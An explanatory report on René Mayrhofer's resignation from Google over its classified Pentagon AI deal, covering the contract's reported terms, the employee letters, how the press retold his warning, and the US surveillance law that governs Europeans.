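# René Mayrhofer's warning about Google's Pentagon AI deal and European researchers

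## What did Google agree with the Pentagon, and who is René Mayrhofer?

René Mayrhofer is an Austrian computer scientist and a professor at Johannes Kepler University (JKU) in Linz. He worked for Google on the security of Android, its phone operating system, until he resigned in May 2026 in protest at an agreement that lets the US Department of Defense use Google's AI models for classified work. In his farewell note, dated 18 May and made public in June, he wrote that the US government had become hostile to him as a European academic, and that Google's AI would likely be used against him and other EU citizens.

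Under the reported terms of an agreement made in late April 2026, the Pentagon may use Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models, for any purpose that is lawful for the US government. Since 2025 the Trump administration has called the Pentagon the Department of War, which Mayrhofer writes as "Ministry of War". Both the Pentagon and Google's staff still had a dispute from 2018 in mind when the deal was made.

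### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

Google was the Pentagon's partner on Project Maven, a programme that used AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones as one stage in selecting targets. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested and several resigned. Management held out at first, then chose not to renew the contract (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Mayrhofer (2026) recalls signing that year's open letter in *Why I'm Forced to Say Farewell*. The Maven name stayed in use after Google left. By 2026 the data-analysis company Palantir had a Maven toolkit running on classified networks with an AI model from one of Google's rivals inside it, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

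Also in 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles that included a list headed "Applications we will not pursue". The list covered weapons and anything else designed or used mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and anything whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. According to Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract that year because of the list. Alex Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, and left over the 2026 deal, so his account is an insider's but not neutral.

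On 4 February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote the post announcing the change. According to Turner, Google now judges case by case whether the benefits of a piece of work "substantially outweigh the harms", whereas the old list ruled out some work in advance.

Google had meanwhile returned to defence work. It won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and deployed Gemini to three million Pentagon personnel, The Next Web reported. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to help it develop AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The classified 2026 agreement therefore extended an existing relationship.

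### The deal, from January to May 2026

Turner writes that on 9 January 2026 the Pentagon gave all its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts that allow "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose model Claude was already on classified networks, refused because it wanted to keep limits on autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of people inside the United States. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

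Some officials doubted that Google would be a dependable replacement because they remembered that it had dropped a military contract after staff protests, the New York Times reported on 18 March in a passage quoted by Turner. Several Google researchers had also just signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which added to the worry. But protest inside Google had become harder. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven (and is not the Fortune reporter of the same surname), told the magazine that the company had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

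Negotiations were still open on Monday 27 April, when hundreds of employees sent Pichai a letter urging him to refuse classified military work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) appeared shortly after noon, Washington time. Google and the Pentagon signed at 4 p.m. that day, according to a person familiar with the matter cited on Tuesday in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The article gives no time zone, but 4 p.m. on either US coast would be roughly four to seven hours after the first report. If the source is right, the letter came too late to have much chance of changing the outcome.

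The news site The Information broke the story, quoting the term "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* dates that report to Tuesday 28 April. Turner, in California, dates it to the 27th and learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. He says Google never announced it internally. A week later, an unnamed DeepMind researcher gave Nolan much the same account, saying the closest thing to an announcement was a memo about responsible AI and military partnerships that did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement.

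On the Tuesday, a Google spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that the company had amended its contract with the Pentagon and that the deal included API access, which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model and receive its answers. In a statement to Reuters, quoted in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026), Google referred to "our commercial models, including on Google infrastructure". By that description, the Pentagon was getting general-purpose models rather than ones Google had built for military use.

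The Pentagon made its own announcement on Friday 1 May. The morning press release named seven companies: Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) and a start-up, Reflection. The department added Oracle a few hours later, so stories from that morning list seven companies and later ones list the correct total of eight. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* now lists all eight, as does *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), which Senator Warren's office sent on 2 July. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract and others were still finalising details. The department gave no start date and no prices.

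### Which letter had how many signatures?

Published counts of protesting staff range from about 200 to about 1,000, partly because there were two open letters. Google and OpenAI employees wrote one together in February, during Anthropic's dispute, under the slogan "We Will Not Be Divided". They wanted the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" against the Pentagon's demands, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Fortune (2026) identified those demands as domestic mass surveillance and autonomous lethal targeting.

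The letter of 27 April came from Google staff alone, and they went further by asking for no classified work of any kind. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed it, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The signatories worried about lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but also about uses that go "beyond" these, according to a passage of the letter quoted in Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026).

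| Letter | Signatures | Date of count or report | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, Google and OpenAI staff | over 160 from Google, over 40 from OpenAI | 26 February | Axios |
| February, Google and OpenAI staff | nearly 900 from both companies | 10 March | Fortune |
| April, Google staff to Pichai | more than 560 | 28 April | The Next Web |
| April, Google staff to Pichai | more than 580 | 27 April | The Next Web |
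| April, Google staff to Pichai | more than 600 | 27 April | AFP, Quartz |
| April, Google staff to Pichai | around 1,000 | 4 May | Nolan, from one unnamed researcher |

The figures of 560, 580 and 600 all refer to the April letter within about a day of its release. They do not rise consistently with the date of publication, so the outlets were probably using counts from different hours. "More than 600" is the best figure for the time of the signing, and Turner, who signed the letter, also gives it. The later figure of around 1,000 comes from only one person.

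The remaining figure, 950, comes from TechCrunch's article of 28 April, *Google expands Pentagon's access to its AI after Anthropic's refusal*. It refers to Google employees who wanted the company to follow Anthropic's lead and not sell AI to the Pentagon without similar guardrails. This matches the aims of the February letter. The April letter's signatories wanted no classified work even with guardrails, and they numbered only a little over 600 the day before the article. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* puts the February letter at almost a thousand names, although that total includes OpenAI staff. The 950 therefore most likely refers to the February letter, but this is an inference because TechCrunch did not name the letter.

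Turner also organised an internal petition in late February, addressed to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. About 250 people from Google DeepMind and Google's research division signed it. The totals above don't include these signatures.

### Why Google cannot watch classified work

Classified work is government work on secret information. The Pentagon sorts its networks by "impact level", and the May agreements cover the top two. Impact Level 6 is for information classified up to the "secret" level (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). Impact Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The Pentagon expects the companies' models to help on these networks with "warfighting, intelligence, and enterprise operations". Enterprise operations are roughly the Pentagon's office work.

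When an ordinary business customer uses an AI model, the requests arrive on servers that the AI company runs, so the company can keep records, search them for signs of abuse and cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Classified networks are closed to the outside, so the requests, the documents sent with them and the model's answers stay inside, where only people with a security clearance and an official reason may look at them. Google's statement doesn't rule out that some of the hardware is its own, and a few cleared employees may well help to run it. But the engineers who build Gemini cannot find out what an analyst typed into it or what anyone did with the answer.

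An organiser of the April letter told AFP that classified workloads are "by definition opaque", which is why the signatories wanted Google to refuse them outright. Staff have little reason to rely on a promise about particular uses if they cannot check whether the customer keeps it. Turner makes a similar criticism of the revised principles, arguing that Google can hardly weigh benefits against harms when it does not know the uses. As an example, he writes that Anthropic's chief executive still does not know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

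Secrecy also makes Mayrhofer's warning hard to confirm or refute. He and his former colleagues would not normally hear of it if the Pentagon used Gemini against people in Europe, and Google would have trouble proving that this had never happened. Warren's office complained in its July letter that even Congress and the public hear nothing about how the department uses these tools. Readers therefore have to judge the warning by other evidence, such as the terms of the contract, surveillance law, and the US government's conduct.

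### Mayrhofer's career and his role in 2026

Mayrhofer was an academic before he joined Google and remained one while he worked there. He had been professor of mobile computing at the Upper Austria University of Applied Sciences in Hagenberg, a guest professor in Vienna and a research fellow at Lancaster University in Britain. By his own account, he had studied Android's security from the outside since 2009 and found it frustratingly hard to get through to the people who built it. In 2017 Google offered him the post of Director of Android Platform Security, and he moved to its headquarters in Mountain View, California. In 2019 USENIX, an association for computing research, described him as on leave from JKU in Linz but still supervising its doctoral and master's students.

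His list of achievements from those years includes full encryption by default in Android 10, even on the cheapest phones, encrypted backups, and "Insider Attack Resistance". He says the team's work protected users even from "a potentially malicious sub-part of Google itself". Engineers in his field routinely treat their own employer as a possible attacker, and he had done so long before he fell out with Google.

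Reports differ on his position when he left. Business Insider's *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), the first report of his resignation, describes him as a serving director. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has 'Lost Its Moral Compass'* describes him as joining as director and later moving to a principal engineering role. His biographies and departure post support the view that he had stepped down as director. The speaker biography for a 2024 conference talk, *The critical path to implant backdoors and potential mitigation techniques*, already lists the directorship as a previous post and describes him as head of JKU's Institute of Networks and Security. According to Google Research's profile page, *Rene Mayrhofer*, he "was heading" the Android team and now advises it. In the social media post announcing his departure, available through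 Elektrine, he described his work for the team since returning to Austria "a couple of years ago" as part-time.

When Mayrhofer resigned in 2026, he was a professor in Linz and a former Google director working part-time for his old team. He gave up influence over a system with billions of users but kept his main profession, and he was freer to leave than most of the employees who signed the April letter.

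Mayrhofer also had not worked on what he was protesting against. The deal provides access to Gemini models, and neither Google nor the Pentagon has described Android security as part of it. He writes that he "was never really involved with the cloud side of things", and complains that management did not discuss its military agreements with staff. He had deep knowledge of how Google protects its users' phones, but probably knew little more about the contract than he could read in the press.

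## What did Mayrhofer say about Europeans, and how was it reported?

Mayrhofer sent colleagues a farewell note dated 18 May, three weeks after Google and the Pentagon signed the deal, and later posted it on his website. Much of the note describes how Google changed between 2017 and 2026. His claims about Europeans come late, in a single passage, and most news reports left them out or made them sound more tentative than they were.

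### What the note covers

The note begins with the 2017 job offer. Donald Trump was already president, and Mayrhofer writes that he and his family had qualms, but that Trump seemed "contained, even ineffective" at the time. His distrust of Trump's government therefore predates the deal.

Several things outweighed Mayrhofer's qualms. Android had just passed two billion users, and anyone could read most of its code. Google expected its staff to bring their own values to work, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still took tough questions from employees every week. He writes that, for a tenured professor of computer security, no other place in Silicon Valley came as close to the spirit of academia. Colleagues reacted to the news with congratulations and "fierce jealousy".

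He also writes that his team's motto was to "make things so secure that we ourselves can't break them", whether the phone cost $1,000 or $100 and whether its owner was a celebrity or a refugee. He says the team put users first, occasionally even against the business interests of other Google products. He remembers that Google cancelled contracts with the Pentagon after employees spoke up. This is a little generous to Google, which only declined to renew its Project Maven contract.

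Mayrhofer then complains that management has "quietly abandoned" the goal of becoming carbon-neutral because AI models use so much energy, and he considers the military agreements "worse". He objects to the phrase "any lawful purpose" because, he writes, what the current US government counts as lawful has been "repeatedly demonstrated to be in violation of international laws". If he is right, a contract that permits everything lawful restrains the government very little. This matters more to foreigners than to Americans, who can rely on the US constitution and domestic courts.

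He adds that "none of this is being debated or communicated within the company". Taken literally, that is too strong, because hundreds of employees had signed a letter about classified work and management had sent staff a memo saying that Google "proudly" works with the US military, according to Fortune (2026). But his complaint about how management took the decision fits the accounts of Turner and an unnamed DeepMind researcher, who said there was no proper announcement.

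He then explains that, as a pacifist, he decided long ago not to work for "militaries engaging in offensive warfare", adding in brackets that "strictly defensive action is somewhat different", according to eWeek. He could in principle accept a contract to help a country defend itself, but the Pentagon deal is not limited to defense. This would have been reason enough for him to resign even if the deal had posed no danger to Europeans.

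### Three claims about Europe

Mayrhofer makes three claims in the passage on Europe, and he is not equally sure of them:

- The US government has become hostile to him as a European academic.
- "Any lawful purpose" "will absolutely include" mass surveillance of EU citizens.
- Google's AI products "will likely be used directly against me and mine", a line quoted in People Matters' *Google security director resigns, says company has 'abandoned its moral compass'*.

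Only the claim about hostility describes something that has already happened, so it is the easiest to check. The link he gives for it concerns a warning that Ghent University in Belgium sent to its staff. According to Belga's *UGent warns of possible academic risks in cooperating with US under Trump*, the university wrote that recent US measures were putting pressure on academic freedom and university autonomy. It told academics and students travelling to the United States to expect stricter border controls, and warned them that criticising the US government could have consequences. It also said that anyone whom US authorities question about diversity or climate policy should first consult the university's North America Platform or its human rights team. The Brussels Times' *Ghent University warns against collaborating with US under Trump* adds that the university advised against hasty answers.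 A French report appears to have named a different Belgian university, but both Belga and The Brussels Times name Ghent.

Ghent University's warning shows that it thought its academics were at risk. The warning is weaker evidence that the United States was hostile to them, because a careful employer may warn its staff before much has happened. It also fits Mayrhofer's case only loosely, since he works on phone security in Austria and Ghent singled out diversity and climate policy. His claim needs support from the wider record of how the United States has treated European academics.

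The surveillance claim is harder to judge, partly because "include" is ambiguous. Mayrhofer may mean that the contract permits mass surveillance of EU citizens, or that the US government will actually use Google's models to carry it out.

Mayrhofer links the phrase "any lawful purpose" to Fortune's 4 May article on the waning power of employee protest at Google, which reports that other AI companies have also accepted the term for classified systems. The article is evidence of what the Pentagon is permitted to do, but doesn't show how it uses that permission. "Absolutely" is therefore much easier to defend if he was talking about the contract, since US law allows far more surveillance of foreigners abroad than of Americans. If he was predicting what the government will do, he claimed more than he could know from outside a classified network.

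Mayrhofer is less confident when he writes about himself, moving from "absolutely" to "likely". He writes that the deal "implies" that Google's AI will be used against him and his, presumably meaning his family, so he is drawing an inference rather than reporting something he has learned. His reasoning seems to be that if the United States monitors EU citizens on a large scale and uses AI to sift what it collects, his own messages could be included, even if no American official has heard of him.

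Two gaps remain. The Pentagon would have to choose Gemini for this work, although it has agreements with seven other companies for its classified networks. And "directly against" suggests more than a stray record in a database. The claim about hostility helps with the second gap because it gives a reason officials might take an interest in a European professor, who would otherwise be in the same position as any other EU citizen.

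The passage makes one claim about the present, one about what a contract allows or will lead to, and one personal forecast. The evidence Mayrhofer links to is relevant to the first and to part of the second. Neither the Ghent warning nor the contract term documents a case of anyone using Google's AI against a European.

### Targets first, colleagues second

In this passage, Mayrhofer discusses Europeans as people the US government might watch. He does not argue that the deal makes working at Google hard for its European employees, or that European universities must stop working with the company. His own part-time arrangement had suited him well, and he says it let him do some good.

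Mayrhofer did describe the deal's consequences for research in a separate social media post, available through Elektrine. He calls the deal "completely misaligned with my personal ethical principles" and says that he can no longer act as a contact point for teams inside Google. He remains interested in Android, especially its open-source part, and invites other researchers to contact him about academic collaboration on subjects including private digital identity, secure messaging and operating system security.

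Outsiders had struggled to reach the Android team before Mayrhofer joined it. As a professor in Linz who also worked on the team, he gave European researchers a contact there. They lost that contact because he chose to resign, not because the Pentagon had done anything to them.

### His notice period

Mayrhofer's notice period ran until 31 August 2026, fifteen weeks after the date on the note, and he planned to spend it handing over his projects. He was therefore still a Google employee when the press reported the story in June.

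eWeek reported that Mayrhofer immediately withdrew from anything connected to AI systems that might fall under the deal. This condition is broad because he could not know which systems the Pentagon would use. Since he was an Android engineer, the withdrawal may have changed little in practice.

### The internal note and the web version

At least two versions of the text are in circulation. Business Insider obtained the one Mayrhofer had sent to colleagues and reported on it around 10 June. The version on his website is marked "Last updated on 2026-06-07", but that does not establish whether the page was already public when Business Insider published its article.

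Where the internal and website versions can be compared, they differ slightly in wording but not in substance. In the internal version, as quoted by Business Today (2026), management has abandoned "the goals" to become carbon-neutral, and "the current Google management" is signing deals with the Ministry of War. The website version has "its goals" and "Google management" instead, which puts slightly less emphasis on the people now in charge.

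Reports differ on whether they include his exception for defensive action. eWeek, which took the sentence from the website, includes the exception in brackets. Business Today and TechSpot's *Android engineer leaves Google amid concerns over defense partnerships*, which both relied on Business Insider's report, end the quotation at "offensive warfare". It is more likely that journalists cut the exception, as they often do with bracketed text, than that Mayrhofer added it before he put the note online, but the quotations alone are not enough to be sure.

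Mayrhofer later added a comment to the web page, probably after the first wave of press coverage. In it, he explains that his only aim was to be transparent and, he hoped, to get the facts straight. According to Computerworld's *Magtfuld Google-direktør smækker med døren* (2026), a Danish report of 18 June, he originally meant the note only for colleagues at Google and a small group of academic partners. TelecomLive's *Google’s Android security head resigns* reports that it had "spread far wider than he expected".

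Mayrhofer was writing for colleagues, which helps to explain his tone. People who had worked with him for years would know his views on privacy and would read "will absolutely include" as the judgement of a colleague who was angry and sad to be leaving, not as a legal opinion. He has stood by the text. He confirmed to the press that it was genuine and said that Google still had "very good" people but that they had less and less influence on the company's direction, TechSpot reported.

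### How the press retold the passage on Europe

Business Insider's article turned "will absolutely include" into "could include". The reporters had the internal version, whose wording might conceivably have been milder, but the versions otherwise differ so slightly that paraphrasing is the more likely explanation. Many outlets relied on that article. In Sweden, Stenlund (2026), in *Google-chef lämnar i protest*, credited it for the quotation about Google's moral compass. People Matters relied on India Today, so its report was at least one step removed from the note.

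| Outlet | Date | What became of the surveillance claim |
|---|---|---|
| Business Insider | around 10 June | "will absolutely include" becomes "could include" |
| Business Today | 12 June | no mention |
| eWeek | 12 June | no mention |
| TechSpot | 12 June | Google's AI "could be used for mass surveillance", including of European citizens |
| Stenlund | 13 June | a general worry about surveillance and US politics, with no mention of Europeans |
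| Computerworld | 18 June | no mention |
| People Matters | undated | the contract term "could eventually enable forms of mass surveillance" |

None of these seven reports conveys how certain Mayrhofer was about surveillance. Changing "will" to "could" makes him sound cautious and his claim easier to accept, since hardly anyone would deny that a military with access to a powerful AI model could use it to monitor foreigners. His actual claim is stronger and needs more evidence, and a reader who knows only the softened version cannot judge whether he has it.

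Oddly, the Danish and Swedish reports leave out that his warning was about EU citizens, even though they were written for EU citizens. They describe him only as a pacifist who thought Google had lost its way. People Matters, a human resources publication, printed the line about "me and mine", the most personal sentence in the passage. But it reduced the claim about hostility to a concern, "as a European academic", about how governments might deploy AI, so readers have to guess why he thought anyone would use the technology against him.

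The least accurate report came from a news digest, which said Mayrhofer had warned that the deal could put European researchers in a "tough spot". That phrase does not appear in the web text. It implies that researchers face an awkward choice, perhaps about whether to accept Google's money or keep working with its engineers. Mayrhofer was writing about EU citizens in general, most of whom have no dealings with Google's researchers and no such choice to make.

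Some reports also got other parts of the note wrong. Mayrhofer wrote that he could not be involved with "proactively harming people". TechSpot changed the verb and put the words after "Google's willingness to", which turned a statement about his own conscience into an accusation that Google was willing to harm people. In its headline, People Matters reported him as saying that Google "abandoned" its moral compass, but he wrote "lost".

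Computerworld reported that the decision to leave had not been easy for Mayrhofer, but TelecomLive's headline quotes him as saying that it "has been easy because it has become…", cutting off the last word. Business Today's account of Business Insider's report gives that word as "unavoidable". The direct quotation is more reliable than Computerworld's description. Mayrhofer was sad to leave but did not find the decision hard.

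Business Today also wrote that Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, cited a similar reason for leaving the company. eWeek, Stenlund and People Matters report only that Kirsch publicly criticised the deal, so the claim that he resigned is probably a mistake.

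## Do the deal's limits protect people outside the United States?

Mayrhofer's claim about EU citizens depends on what the contract allows and on what US law treats as lawful. The full contract is classified, according to Engadget, so outsiders know its terms only from The Information's anonymous source and from passages quoted by other journalists. Nothing in those passages protects Europeans from surveillance. Any protection they have comes from US surveillance law, which protects foreigners abroad far less than it protects Americans, and from a presidential order that any president can withdraw.

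### The reported terms, one by one

The deal's broadest term lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". AI companies usually list forbidden uses for their products, but this term forbids only illegal ones. The reports don't specify which country's law applies. In a contract between an American company and the US government it is presumably American law, so an operation that breaks Austrian or EU law could still be allowed.

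According to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, one sentence of the contract deals with domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It describes the models as "not intended for" these purposes and adds that the Pentagon "should not" use them that way, but it ends with the qualification "without appropriate human oversight and control". Some reports made this qualified wording sound like a ban. For example, heise online's *Google closes AI deal with Pentagon* describes a clause that "excludes" these uses.

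Charlie Bullock, a senior researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, argued in a post quoted by Transformer that the deal's "should not" is weaker than "shall not" or "will not" and "imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon". Lawyers normally use "shall" to create a duty, and failing in that duty breaches the contract. "Should" normally expresses a recommendation. The deal's other phrase, "not intended for", is weaker still because it only describes the product's purpose. If an official ignored this wording, Google could object but would struggle to show a breach. However, Bullock was judging a published extract, and a definition elsewhere in the classified text could make the wording firmer.

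The sentence is also ambiguous, because the words about human oversight may apply only to autonomous weapons or also to domestic mass surveillance. On the second reading, even domestic mass surveillance would be acceptable with suitable human oversight. Google's public statement does not resolve the ambiguity, because the spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* used almost the same wording.

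Under another term, the agreement "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". If a Google employee with a security clearance learned that analysts were using Gemini to profile European academics, the company could not stop them by citing its own principles. It would have to argue that the work was unlawful, after the government's lawyers had already decided that it was lawful.

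Finally, Google must help adjust its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. AI companies train their models to refuse certain requests and add filters that block others. A commercial model might decline to compile a dossier on a private person. On a closed network, where Google cannot watch for abuse, these refusals may be Google's only working restraint, and the government can ask Google to change them. Bullock reads the contract as apparently requiring Google to remove any safeguard that gets in the way of a lawful purpose.

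Such a term can have harmless reasons. A model that refuses to discuss explosives is little use to a bomb disposal unit. But the reported wording doesn't distinguish between removing that refusal and removing one that protects people's privacy.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits were also about Americans

The "should not" sentence covers only *domestic* mass surveillance, meaning surveillance inside the United States. Changing it to "shall not" and enforcing it strictly would still not protect people in Europe, such as a professor in Linz.

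The same is true of the limits that Google's rivals announced or demanded. Axios reported that Google and OpenAI both say they have the same red lines on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The companies differ mainly in who controls the safeguards. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, while Google agreed to adjust its own on request. OpenAI could use that discretion to make its models refuse to help with surveillance of foreigners, including Europeans, but its announced red line doesn't commit it to do so.

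Google's agreement lacks the restrictions that Anthropic had put in its own Pentagon contract, according to The Next Web. Anthropic went furthest in seeking limits, and accepted a long legal fight rather than give them up, but its demand on surveillance concerned people inside the United States. Even if the Pentagon had agreed to that demand in full, it could still have used Claude to sift through Europeans' messages.

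The American debate takes this form because it is largely about the US constitution. In February Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, wrote that mass surveillance "violates the Fourth Amendment", which protects people against unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the amendment does not cover searches of a foreigner's property abroad when the person has no substantial connection to the United States. An argument based on the Fourth Amendment therefore mostly does not apply to foreigners abroad.

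The April letter to Pichai was broader. In the passage quoted by heise online, it objected to "mass surveillance" without the word "domestic". The same article reports that the Pentagon says it has no interest in using AI for mass surveillance. As paraphrased there, that statement isn't restricted to Americans either, but it describes what the department currently wants and doesn't bind it.

### Section 702 after its repeal

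The contract permits whatever is lawful, so the effective limits are those in US surveillance law. The best-known part of that law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, let agencies order American communications companies to hand over the messages of non-US persons abroad without a separate court order for each person. Non-US persons are, broadly, people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents.

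The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the programme once a year. It reviews the categories of information the government wants and the procedures for choosing targets, but not the individual names. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, lists the conditions for choosing someone. The target must be a non-US person, reasonably believed to be outside the United States, and likely to have, receive or communicate foreign intelligence information. Nobody has to suspect the person of a crime. The information must also fall under an approved topic. So far these are foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, drugs.

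ODNI estimates there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up about 20 per cent from 291,824 in 2024. The total includes groups and organisations as well as individuals, and it isn't divided by nationality, so it doesn't show how many Europeans were targets. It also leaves out people whose messages to a target the agencies obtained along with the target's own.

Whether surveillance under Section 702 is mass surveillance depends on the definition, and Mayrhofer does not give one. ODNI says that "bulk collection is not permitted" under Section 702, because an official has to justify each phone number or email address. Critics can reply that a programme with a third of a million targets, each with many correspondents, is massive by any ordinary standard. Both descriptions are accurate. If Mayrhofer means indiscriminate collection, Section 702 is a poor example and he would need to cite other powers.

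Section 702 was repealed automatically on 12 June 2026 because Congress had not renewed it, but surveillance under it continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that, under the transition rules, orders already in force remain valid until they expire. The court reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March. The agencies can therefore keep collecting until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

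Without a renewal, the government would generally need a court order for each target of surveillance that Section 702 used to cover. It would have to show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. This would be a big change for Europeans, because most of the 349,823 Section 702 targets would presumably not meet that standard. ODNI counted only 606 targets in 2025 under the powers that already require probable cause, and 557 of them were non-US persons.

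The government is trying to avoid that outcome. In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrives. On 18 November it was still unsettled whether the bill would include it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In June two senior Republican senators had asked for an executive order to fill the gap "if necessary".

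Opponents of a simple renewal want agencies to obtain a warrant before they search the collected messages for Americans' communications. Officials could still search Europeans' messages without a warrant. ODNI's summary of the official statistics reports that the FBI used 7,413 search terms about Americans in 2025, but it gives no figure for searches about foreigners.

### The two executive orders

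Section 702 covers surveillance with the help of American companies. When US agencies intercept communications abroad, for example from a cable or satellite link, they mostly rely on Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents have amended. No court approves foreign targets under this order, even as a group. The order has no expiry date, so the repeal of Section 702 did not affect it. It can also support bulk collection, in which an agency takes in a whole stream of communications and looks for the useful ones afterwards. Bulk collection fits Mayrhofer's phrase "mass surveillance" much better than Section 702 does.

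Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in October 2022, limits both kinds of surveillance. The surveillance must serve one of a dozen listed objectives and be necessary and proportionate. Agencies may collect in bulk only if they cannot reasonably get the information by targeting someone, and then only for a shorter list of purposes, such as countering terrorism or espionage. The order also forbids surveillance meant to suppress criticism, dissent or the free expression of ideas. That rule is probably the most valuable one for an outspoken European professor like Mayrhofer, because on paper it makes it illegal to surveil him as punishment for his note.

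The order lets the president add objectives, and keep the additions secret if publishing them would endanger national security. Europeans can complain under the order, but the final stage is a Data Protection Review Court in the Justice Department. The court's independence comes only from the executive order, which the president can change at any moment, according to noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. noyb, the privacy group of the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, is campaigning against the arrangement, but it is right that the court has no basis in an act of Congress.

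The order seems to have been in force in November 2026. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) describes American and European officials as still defending the data agreement that depends on it at that time, with neither side speaking of a withdrawal.

### The Data Privacy Framework in the EU courts

That agreement is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. EU law restricts the export of personal data to countries with weaker protection. In 2023 the European Commission decided, partly because of the safeguards in Executive Order 14086, that companies which join the framework protect data well enough to receive it freely. More than 3,700 organisations had joined by November 2026.

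The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, had struck down two earlier agreements in cases brought by Schrems, the second in 2020. It found that US surveillance practices did not meet European standards of privacy and redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

The third agreement has survived so far. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it, arguing that the review court was not independent and that US agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October (Case C-703/25 P), with the United States among the other parties, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*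 (2025). The appeal was still pending in November 2026. EU Law Analysis (2025) points out that it may not settle whether the safeguards are good enough. Because Latombe sued directly, he had to prove that the agreement affected him personally as well as that it was unlawful, and the judges could reject his case on the first point alone.

A further dispute began on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC enforces the promises that companies make under the framework, and noyb argues that it is no longer independent. Louisa Klingvall, a European Commission official, replied that the ruling mainly affects the commercial side of the framework rather than government access to data. Her reply is persuasive on that point, since the FTC does not supervise intelligence agencies, but it doesn't remove the older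 objection that the president controls the order behind the review court. Schrems told Duball's organisation in August that his team was drafting a new challenge, which it had not yet filed.

Even a complete victory for Latombe would not directly restrain the Pentagon. The Court of Justice can remove a legal basis for companies to send data to America, but it has no power over US agencies or Google's contract with them. It can influence the US government indirectly, as it did when the Biden administration created the review court because the 2020 judgment had found the earlier remedies inadequate. Another defeat might lead the US government to offer more or to stop trying.

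### One email from Linz

A hypothetical example shows how these rules work together. A professor in Linz uses Gmail to write to an Austrian ministry official about a planned digital identity system.

1. **Choosing a target.** Under Section 702, an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for intercepting communications, can select the official's email address if the official is likely to have foreign intelligence information. Foreign governments are an approved topic, so this may be easy to justify. The professor doesn't have to be a target, because the agency receives the official's correspondence with everyone. Executive Order 14086 adds that the surveillance must be necessary and proportionate.
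2. **Collecting the email.** If the official also uses an American email service, the government can direct that company to hand over the message. If the professor is the target, the company is Google. Providers must still obey after the June repeal, as McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, explains. If both people used European services, the NSA could try to intercept the message abroad under Executive Order 12333. End-to-end encryption would keep the content from the provider, though not the record of who wrote to whom.
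3. **Storing it.** The court-approved "minimisation" procedures under Section 702 limit how long agencies keep messages and with whom they share them. Their specific restrictions protect information about Americans. Executive Order 14086 partly makes up for this by requiring agencies to apply comparable standards to foreigners' personal information.
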